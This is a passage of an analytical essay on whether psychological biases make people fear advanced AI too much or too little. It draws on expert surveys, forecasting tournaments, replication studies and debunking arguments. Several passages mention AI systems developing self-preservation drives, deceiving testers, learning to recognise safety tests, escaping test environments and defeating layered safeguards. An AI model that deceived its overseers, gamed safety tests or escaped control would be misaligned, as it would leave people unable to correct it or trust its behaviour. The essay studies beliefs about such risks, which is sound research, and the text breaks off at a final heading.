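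Selection can greatly affect estimates. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the one that produced the researchers' median of 5 per cent, but their self-selected audience at Harvard started at 50 per cent. Differences in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities, which they say hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the answers, 11 per cent concerned malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent concerned keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. One respondent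 said they were not worried about a Skynet, but about what people would do with much stupider AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. The figure is evidence against the idea that a frightening agent monopolises researchers' attention. It provides little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. About 8 per cent of those invited began the survey, so it too has a selection problem, and the answers predate the break-outs of 2026.

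The 4,260 researchers in the final sample were also much more optimistic about AI than the public. Nine per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent in a 2023 survey of British adults. The two groups disagreed mostly about how much good AI would do. Asked to pick possible harms from a list, both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime.

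*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Language models did not evolve a fear of strangers, but they learned from text that people wrote, and any biases in that text may have affected the 10 per cent estimate.

### The worried know the vocabulary

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the experts most worried about AI tended, if anything, to know more about the subject than the least worried. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) One might expect the reverse if fear drove their estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied (about 10 per cent) rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far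 they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Their opinions formed two clusters, and people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. One cluster views AI as a **controllable tool**. On this view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other views AI as an **uncontrollable agent**. On this view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

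The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is scalable oversight, or keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity with the term would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

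Field gives conflicting figures for how many experts knew that term. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. At least 37 per cent must therefore have heard of it. The gap in knowledge is real but smaller than the abstract suggests.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would mean that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. But concern could just as well lead people to learn about it, much as believers have more reason to study theology, and the faith of theologians doesn't prove that their beliefs are true. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a median estimate of 9 per cent among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little. They warn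 that people may think about a danger because it worries them.

Giving people the knowledge at random would separate the two explanations. Field tried this by having each respondent read one of four passages. They included a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that never mentioned extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but no passage had a clear effect. Only 87 people got this far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short passage also teaches people much less than an education in the subject would.

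Field did not measure fear, so we can't tell from the survey whether people in the second cluster are frightened or have simply reached a different conclusion. The survey also included very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, apparently seven people, judging by the average scores Field reports for them. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study.

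### Four months of argument

If experts disagree because some of them lack information, talking to each other should bring their views closer together. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this on 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to good predictions. They offered cash for accuracy and for persuading others.

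The table shows median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The experts in the last two rows specialize in that threat.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, measured in percentage points. But the ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' was nearly as high for nuclear risk as for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Fear of powerful minds can't explain that pattern, because a virus isn't a powerful mind. General pessimism could explain it, as could a habit of avoiding very small numbers.

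Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. They think this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing the evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when they run little risk of being embarrassed by what happens. As support, they note that those most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

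This is the closest the tournament comes to showing bias among the worried, but it is ambiguous. Anyone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than in 2022 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how many people agree with you is a real mistake, but it is about other people's opinions rather than the risks of AI. The institute also found that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Their task may have been easier, because if most people assume that others think roughly as they do, those whose own views are near the middle will guess well without any special insight. The sceptics were also as unwilling to change their minds as the worried.

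Some participants blamed the format. The debate took place in written comments, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh. The groups' composition may also have mattered. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore comes from people who were already interested in existential risk and were willing to debate it for months.

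A later collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters suggests that more time would not have narrowed the disagreement much. The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by about 20 percentage points, and they expected the short-term evidence they had identified to close only about one of those points. When they considered a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Much of the disagreement was evidently about how soon harm would occur and how severe it would be.

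### Scoring the forecasters

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
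| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. They erred in the same direction four times, which is consistent with bias. These errors are weaker evidence of bias than four independent errors would be, because the rapid improvement of language models caused them all. Underestimating progress also does not necessarily mean underestimating danger.

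Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the existing trend, but the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

Accuracy on these questions had practically no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The result therefore doesn't support either critics who say that good forecasters see through the fear or worried people who say that good forecasters share it. The test had 38 questions, many about things that change slowly, so it may be too weak to reveal a modest connection. More questions will have answers in 2030, including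 whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

More recent surveys suggest that superforecasters have changed their minds about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when an AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters had previously been the group most sceptical of AI progress, though these were not necessarily the same people who took part in 2022.

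The public also thought harm was less likely than experts did. In the panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, the median expert 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. If knowing less about AI made people more prone to an evolved fear of powerful entities, the public should have given the highest figure.

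Experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe, one that kills over a tenth of humanity, depended on how capable they assumed AI would become. They put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI remained an assistant to human workers, and at 10 per cent if by 2030 it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work. Estimates should rise with AI's capability if people's concern reflects the actual danger, and Edward Clint's theory about formidable strangers also predicts this rise. In their written reasons, however, forecasters mostly said that fast progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt, which has little to do with strangers.

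Even careful organisations can misreport what forecasters mean. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of the panel's first results, in *Introducing LEAP*, after a blogger showed that the institute had misdescribed one of the questions. That question asked people to predict others' judgements.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Andrew Ng, who accused campaigners of looking for the most alarming message, has also tried to explain why people who understand AI would warn of extinction. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, he argues that they often benefit from doing so. A company that trains large models can cite the danger to press for rules that burden its competitors. A founder can impress investors, since a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also attract attention, let a politician or a company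 pose as a saviour, and create customers for businesses that help others comply with regulation.

Ng thinks praise and attention can make people more alarmist, and he has seen this happen to people who began with mild statements. Once they have taken a public position, they may also feel obliged to stay consistent with it, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. These pressures are a more plausible explanation of distorted belief than financial incentives, because someone who exaggerates for money may still know what the evidence supports.

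None of these incentives explains the AI Impacts survey results well. Respondents answered anonymously, so a high estimate did not win them praise or investors. If commercial interest inflated estimates, researchers in industry should have given higher ones than academics, but the median was 5 per cent for both. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though few people from industry took part. Incentives may explain some of what executives and campaigners say in public, which is mostly what Ng criticises, but other people have incentives to play the danger down.

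Ng cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says this is why he usually argues about a policy's effects instead. He also discloses that he strongly supports open-source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict.

### Human-like pictures of AI

Experts might also go wrong by imagining AI as a kind of person. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this in the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large journal databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers by removing duplicates and papers that barely touched on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They conclude that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail, and that few papers consider matters such as infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

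Among their examples, one paper defines intelligent machines as sentient ones. Another expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". A third divides the future into the periods before and after AI acquires self-consciousness, while admitting that nobody knows whether it can. A reader who first learned about the subject from these papers could reasonably suspect them of attributing human traits to AI.

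But Bareis and colleagues use a broad concept of anthropomorphism that includes the practice, dating back to Alan Turing, of measuring machines against people in games and tests. Saying that a program plays better chess than any human compares results without attributing human feelings or motives to the program. They also had no comparison group. If papers about AI in medicine or education describe it in equally human terms, then anthropomorphism is common in writing about AI generally and can't explain why some writers fear it.

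Bareis and colleagues also reviewed only peer-reviewed papers because they expected better arguments there, though they acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate. Much of the most influential work on AI risk has appeared in those forms, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The review therefore shows that weak arguments get through peer review, but it can't show that the strongest arguments depend on the same picture.

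One way to check for this bias is to remove the human traits that an argument attributes to AI and see whether its conclusion still follows. Without those traits, the paper about mortality would give no reason to expect AI to have motives. Stuart Russell's conclusion about the coffee robot would still follow, because he never assumed that the robot minded being switched off.

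## Which biases would make people fear advanced AI too little?

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that he expected to make developers underestimate the dangers of their own systems. He wrote it for a paper on AI and human survival, but left it out after a prospective co-author objected that AI researchers would know too little cognitive science to follow it. He published it several years later. Critch thought that, without a mature science of AI safety, developers would rely partly on intuition to judge whether they could control a system and whether its goals were compatible with human survival. He listed five ways in which intuition might mislead them:

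- The illusion of control is expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant.
- Scope insensitivity is reacting in much the same way to a large harm and an enormous one.
- Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing project because one has already put a lot into it.
- The mere-exposure effect is coming to like something through meeting it often.
- Optimism bias is thinking oneself less at risk than one's peers.

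The psychology findings Critch chose have a mixed record when other researchers repeat the experiments. Many famous findings had failed such tests, and he said he had chosen ones that held up.

### Feeling in control

The psychologist Ellen Langer made the illusion of control famous in 1975. In one of her experiments, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, some people were involved with a lottery ticket over several days and others for only one. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to swap each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those involved for several days kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Those involved for longer were also more confident of winning, although the extra days had not improved their chances.

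A developer who has worked on a model for two years might likewise feel surer of controlling it than the tests warrant. Unlike a lottery ticket's odds, though, a model's safety can improve with work, so only the excess confidence would be a bias.

Langer also reported that people were reluctant to part with a ticket they had chosen themselves. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found almost none. In one experiment, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who chose gave an average rating of 5.49, and the others 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of a 50-cent bonus. Langer's participants may have just liked their tickets, or imagined how they would feel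 if a ticket they gave away won. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) describes four failed attempts by other researchers to reproduce her effect.

Early luck seems to create the illusion of control more reliably than choice does. People who win early in a series of coin tosses rate their skill at predicting the results higher than people who lose early rate theirs. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2022, though the effect was smaller than expected. A regulator that had approved 20 models without an accident might credit its inspections, even if none of the 20 could have done serious harm.

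### Safer than the rest

In 1984 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that people tend to think they are less likely than their peers to suffer various misfortunes. According to FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, a 2020 replication found the same tendency, but the effect was weaker (0.40 in the units used for the Corion experiments).

Some of this optimism may be a statistical illusion. If five people in a hundred are heavy smokers with a 40 per cent chance of a lung disease, and the other 95 have a 1 per cent chance, the average risk is about 3 per cent, and those 95 would be right to call their own risk below average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised this kind of objection in 2011. Later experiments that controlled for this effect found no optimism. If anything, participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes, which would be a bias towards fear.

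Extinction would also kill everyone, so people can hardly expect to fare better than their neighbours. Critch worried that developers would think their own systems safer than other people's. The best parallel is a 1981 study in which most drivers rated themselves as safer and more skilful than the median driver, which most drivers can't be. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* reports a successful replication with 1,203 people.

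AI companies can all consider themselves better than their rivals without obvious error if each picks the measure on which it leads, just as drivers can if one values caution and another quick reactions. But of five companies, at most two can be less likely than the middle one to cause a catastrophe. If all five believe they are, each has a reason to race ahead so that a more dangerous rival doesn't get there first. Researchers could look for this bias by anonymously surveying staff at every company about the safety of all five.

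### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine a company that could build a plane invisible to radar, although a rival was already selling a better one. When the company had spent most of its research budget on the plane, 41 of 48 people said it should spend the rest to finish it. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 said it should go ahead. People also thought a project more likely to succeed if they had invested in it, so past spending can distort beliefs as well as choices.

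The difference between 85 and 17 per cent is large, but in some experiments of this kind the project that has already received money is also closer to completion, which can be a good reason to continue. Attempts to repeat related studies have had mixed results. In 1976 Barry Staw reported that people put more money into a failing investment when they were responsible for it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no such effect among 365 people, who "simply invested more in more promising projects". *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Arkes and Blumer attributed the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, with 659 participants, confirmed two of three later findings about waste, with smaller effects than in the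 original studies.

Suppose a company spends $5 billion training a model and then finds that it deceives its testers. The company should compare the future costs of repairing the model and of starting again, and consider the risk that a repair would only hide the problem. If managers can't bear to waste the $5 billion, they will favour the repair and may convince themselves that it worked. A regulator that has spent years building its rules around one safety test could be similarly slow to admit that models have learned to recognise the test.

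### Numbers too large to feel

In a survey described in Yudkowsky (2008), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Exxon paid for the research, expecting litigation after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. But Yudkowsky cites a similar result for human deaths. When researchers made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600 times higher, people offered only four times as much to remove it.

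Later evidence is mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their basic analysis left it unclear whether the size of the spill affected the answers. Yudkowsky also cites a 1997 paper as evidence that each additional death matters less to people as the total grows. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* records that three attempts to repeat that paper's first experiment all found the opposite. Another theory is that people pay less attention to amounts when something stirs their feelings. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists a replication that supported this, but the effect explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

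A regulator insensitive to scope might demand similar precautions against an AI accident that could kill a million people and one that could kill all eight billion, although the second is 8,000 times as deadly. Critch acknowledged that the bias can also exaggerate risks. Someone who treats every AI hazard as a disaster will overreact to the small ones.

### Disasters nobody remembers

Yudkowsky argues that the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction, because humanity has never experienced one. He compares this to how people judge floods. Research on flood plains found that residents tend to treat the worst recent flood as roughly the worst possible. When dams and levees stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through can do enough damage to raise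 the average yearly loss.

Safety measures that catch an AI's minor misbehaviour could have the same effect on developers, who would see fewer things go wrong. The break-outs of 2026 gave everyone examples to remember. These may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine, but people could also treat them as the worst an escaped AI can do.

The availability heuristic can also increase fear, since anyone can recall *Terminator*. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring up the film as if it were a historical precedent. He also notes that in films the world is usually saved, so such films might make people expect a robot attack and expect to survive it.

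A reassuring story can be as vivid and misleading as a disaster story. Suppose humanity will be safe only if a company's tests, its monitoring software, an off switch, government inspectors and a treaty all work. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. If they are instead backups for one another, and any one of them is enough, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards really are backups, and on whether one clever AI could defeat them all in the same way.

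People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Extinction could happen in many ways, so someone who considers each way separately and dismisses it as unlikely may fear extinction too little.

Yudkowsky's last example is that people look to each other to judge whether something is wrong. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to seep under a door. Seventy-five per cent of people who were alone reported it, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. Employees of an AI company who are privately alarmed might likewise see that their colleagues look calm and conclude that nothing is wrong, while those colleagues draw the same conclusion from them.

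### Explaining the sceptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, explains why people doubt the dangers of AI in much the way that Edward Clint explains why people fear them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) attributes some of the doubt to people who have no training in the subject or are experts in a different field. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers know how to build AI but not necessarily how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. He says other sceptics belong to organisations devoted to scepticism, haven't read the literature, have met only weak versions of its arguments, or have a conflict of interest.

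Yampolskiy adds optimism bias and confirmation bias. Following the risk researcher Seth Baum, he also includes the threat that AI poses to people's sense of self-worth. A person who takes pride in being clever may not want to believe that a machine will soon be cleverer. He concludes that AI researchers lack "an adequate amount of fear".

Yampolskiy's account is somewhat easier to test than Clint's, but the results are mixed. If conflicts of interest made researchers too calm, those in industry should give lower estimates of extinction risk than academics, but they didn't in AI Impacts' survey. Field's finding that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety fits Yampolskiy's account better, though it doesn't show that ignorance made them calm. Yampolskiy doesn't measure how common any of his proposed causes are.

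Yampolskiy's categories also cover almost everyone who might disagree with him. Psychologists who doubt the danger count as non-experts, and AI researchers who doubt it count as lacking the right expertise. That leaves AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if the field flourished, and suggests asking juries of scientists from other fields to judge the evidence. The idea is sensible but fits poorly with his complaint about outsiders.

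Clint's account has a similar weakness, because it can attribute any fear of a capable machine to instinct. Yudkowsky, who shares Yampolskiy's concern about AI, warns that any unwelcome truth will resemble at least one psychological error. Yampolskiy's replies to the sceptics' arguments are more useful than the rest of his paper, because readers can judge them without knowing the sceptics' motives. For example, some sceptics say that people can always turn off a dangerous AI, and he answers that nobody can simply turn off a computer virus.

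### Money, careers and pride

Yampolskiy compares the AI industry to tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The salaries, shares and reputations of AI researchers and executives depend on continued development, and they may fear that admitting to a danger would lead to expensive safety work, lawsuits or a ban. Andrew Ng has pointed out that they can also profit from exaggerating the danger. A company might do both, telling investors how powerful its next model will be while assuring regulators that its current one is harmless.

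Career pressure can also keep researchers quiet about the dangers of AI. After Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper on how someone might build a malevolent AI on purpose, senior researchers expressed concern that it could affect the funding of AI research. Critch recalls that even in 2018 it was very hard to get academics to agree on any acknowledgement that AI might threaten human survival, because they were afraid of looking weird. This pressure affects what people say before it affects what they believe, but a student who never hears a professor mention the danger might reasonably infer that professors see none. The pressure has probably weakened since hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

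Professional pride can make people hostile to AI but too relaxed about what it might become. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University argue in a 2026 essay that AI threatens the incomes and status of academics, writers and artists. In their view, anxiety and anger lead these people to accept weak arguments against AI, which others supply to get attention. People who aren't threatened join in to show that they are on the right side. The psychologist Paul Bloom has compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

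Their clearest example of a weak argument is that using chatbots harms the climate. By their figures, a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes. They also criticise the argument that language models are too unreliable for serious intellectual work, noting that many critics have used only models that are years out of date. This second argument is the most likely to make people fear advanced AI too little. A professor whose pride depends on ChatGPT merely mimicking text will find it hard to believe that a later system could outwit humanity.

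Kumar and colleagues point out that complaints about data centres' environmental effects increased only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. They do not measure motivated reasoning, however, and the industry's rapid growth at the time could explain the increase just as well. They accept that critics' motives do not make the critics' arguments wrong, and they answer those arguments separately. They also include human extinction among the dangers that people should take more seriously.

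### Does familiarity calm people for good reasons?

The mere-exposure effect is one of the better-supported items on Critch's list. A 1989 review of 208 experiments found it "robust and reliable". If people judge a technology's risks by how much they like it, as the affect heuristic implies, then using a chatbot every day could make them like AI more and so think it safer, even if they learned nothing about its dangers. Developers would be especially susceptible because they spend more time with AI than most people.

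But familiarity can also correct a mistaken feeling. Yudkowsky cites a 2001 study in which financial analysts tended to judge unfamiliar stocks by a general impression, expecting good stocks to be both safer and more profitable. Among stocks they knew well, they expected the riskier ones to pay more, as economic theory predicts. Yudkowsky's own views changed in a similar way. He at first expected AI to bring greater benefits than biotechnology or nanotechnology, and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the problems in detail, he still expected the greatest benefits from AI but worried about it the most.

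Familiarity is a good reason for calm only if the experience would have revealed the danger. Someone who has used a chatbot 1,000 times without harm can be about 95 per cent confident that it does harm in fewer than three uses per 1,000, provided that they would have noticed any harm and that their future use is similar. This is a good reason to stop worrying about everyday use, but it is very weak evidence about whether people could control a far more capable system that nobody has used yet.

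Polls show little sign that the spread of AI has calmed Americans. Their sense of threat from AI rose between 2021 and 2023, and their opinion of its pace changed little during 2026. But bad news about AI arrived along with the products and could have hidden a calming effect. Comparing users with non-users would not show whether using AI calms people, because people who fear AI are probably less likely to use it.

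Researchers could test this better by giving an AI assistant to a random half of a group of people who don't use AI, then asking everyone after six months to estimate the risk of both everyday harms and loss of control. If using the assistant lowered people's estimates for everyday harms, they might have learned from experience. If it lowered their estimates for loss of control just as much, they would probably be relying on a general good feeling about AI.

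### Can opposing biases cancel out?

Many biases can either increase or reduce fear of advanced AI, so counting the biases on each side would not show whether people fear it too much or too little.

| Tendency | How it could cause too little fear | How it could cause too much fear |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on remembered examples | Nobody remembers a human extinction | Everyone remembers *Terminator* |
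| Believing detailed stories | A safety plan has five convincing parts | A disaster story has five convincing steps |
| Judging risk by liking | A helpful chatbot seems safe | An eerie robot seems dangerous |
| Neglecting numbers | Eight billion deaths feel like a million | A 1 in 1,000 chance feels like 1 in 10 |
| Copying other people's reactions | Colleagues seem calm | Strangers online are panicking |

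When two biases work in opposite directions, their relative sizes determine whether someone fears AI too little or too much. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, an expected loss of 80 million lives. Ana neglects probability and reacts as if the chance were 50 per cent. She also neglects scope and reacts as if eight billion deaths were 80 million. Her reaction fits an expected loss of 40 million lives, so she is half as worried as she should be. If she neglected scope less and reacted as if eight billion deaths were 400 million, her reaction would fit an expected loss of 200 million, and she would be two and a half times as worried as she should be.

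Psychologists have measured these biases in dollars offered for birds, lottery tickets kept and points on a nine-point scale, and nobody knows how to convert these into the percentage points of extinction risk that this calculation needs. The biases also affect different people. An overly calm developer and an overly frightened voter may average out to a sensible opinion, but only the developer decides what to build. Critch thought in 2018 that exaggerated fear was not holding AI back, because researchers were well funded and generally optimistic.

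Scoring forecasts measures the combined effect of all these biases, so there is no need to measure each one separately. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, but that error is about speed rather than danger. To measure the net bias about danger, AI companies could predict each year how many of their agents would escape from test environments. A company that kept predicting one escape and having six would be too calm, whichever biases caused the error.

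## Does explaining where a fear comes from show that it is mistaken?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Edward Clint explains why people fear AI, and Roman Yampolskiy explains why other people don't. If explaining a belief were enough to refute it, they would have refuted both the belief that advanced AI is dangerous and the belief that it is safe. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that some say causes self-loathing. The disease may have led Marx to his theory of alienation, but anyone who wants to reject the theory still has to find something wrong with the reasons he gave for it.

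In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism", which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Lewis also imagines someone who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to "work through the sum yourself" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). If the sum is wrong, psychology may then explain the error.

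Lewis accepted that beliefs have causes. In a passage that a reader quotes on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he calls a reason a special kind of cause, and complains that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes. A critic who offered only the story about ancient strangers would be doing the same. Clint mostly avoids this, because he also argues that aggression won't appear in a machine by accident.

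### When a cause does count against a belief

Suppose someone decides whether a mushroom is poisonous by tossing a coin. Anyone who learns about the coin should stop relying on the verdict. Kahane sets out the general form of such a debunking argument, which holds that a belief lacks support because its cause has no connection with whether it is true:

- **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person holds the belief.
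- **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is only about the person's grounds for the belief, so the mushroom may still be poisonous. As Kahane notes, debunking one belief also does not justify the opposite belief, and the beliefs on both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking.

The best-known recent version, Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as their own survival and their children's. Street is arguing against the view that there are truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes. If selection had no connection with those truths, evolved values would match them only by luck. The alternative, that selection led people towards those truths, is a scientific claim, and Street thinks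 a simpler explanation is better: parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is truly good.

Someone who tries to debunk a belief by explaining its origin doesn't have to appeal to evolution. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* quotes philosophers who say that any equally plausible cause unconnected with the truth would work as well, though the article itself argues that some of the empirical details matter. Critics of AI fears could therefore drop Clint's theory and instead blame films, which Agar and Vilaça call an extrinsic cause of worry.

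### What critics would have to show about AI

To establish the causal premise, critics must show that fear did more than play some part in forming the belief. If Albert Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no objection to relativity. Similarly, a childhood terror of robots might lead someone to study AI safety without making their conclusions wrong. Kahane distinguishes a person who looks for good reasons, finds them and believes because of them from a person whose motives also determine which reasons seem good. Only the second is rationalising. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the related point that an explanation of people's mathematical beliefs would be misleading if it left out their ability to recognise good reasons.

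Critics have little evidence that fear influences beliefs about AI this strongly. Clint's extension of his theory to machines is conjecture, and in Field's survey the most worried experts tended to know more about AI safety than the least worried. An experimenter could test the premise by giving people two arguments with the same logical flaw, one concluding that AI is dangerous and the other that it is safe. If frightened people noticed the flaw only in the reassuring argument, fear would be affecting their reasoning. Calm people might make the opposite mistake and notice the flaw only in the argument that AI is dangerous.

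The epistemic premise is harder to defend for beliefs about danger than for beliefs about value. Kahane accepts the usual assumption that human perception evolved because it was reliable about the physical world. An animal that couldn't see cliffs would leave few descendants. Fear of formidable strangers presumably tracked real danger too, since such strangers could do a lot of damage. Critics therefore have to show that the fear stops tracking danger when the stranger is a machine. Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate would help them if it is true and if machines have no other reason to seek power. But whether both conditions hold is part of the original dispute about how AI will behave, so critics can't use a debunking argument to avoid that dispute.

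Street's argument bears more directly on the view that it would be terrible for AIs to replace humanity. Evolution surely helps explain why people prefer their own kind. But Kahane warns that this sort of debunking is hard to limit to particular values, because evolution also helps explain altruism and self-interest. The same debunking would apply when Robin Hanson asks people to think of AIs as their descendants, since few values have a more obvious evolutionary origin than concern for descendants. Street herself concludes that what is valuable depends on what people value, not that people should stop valuing survival.

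### What a feeling of fear is worth

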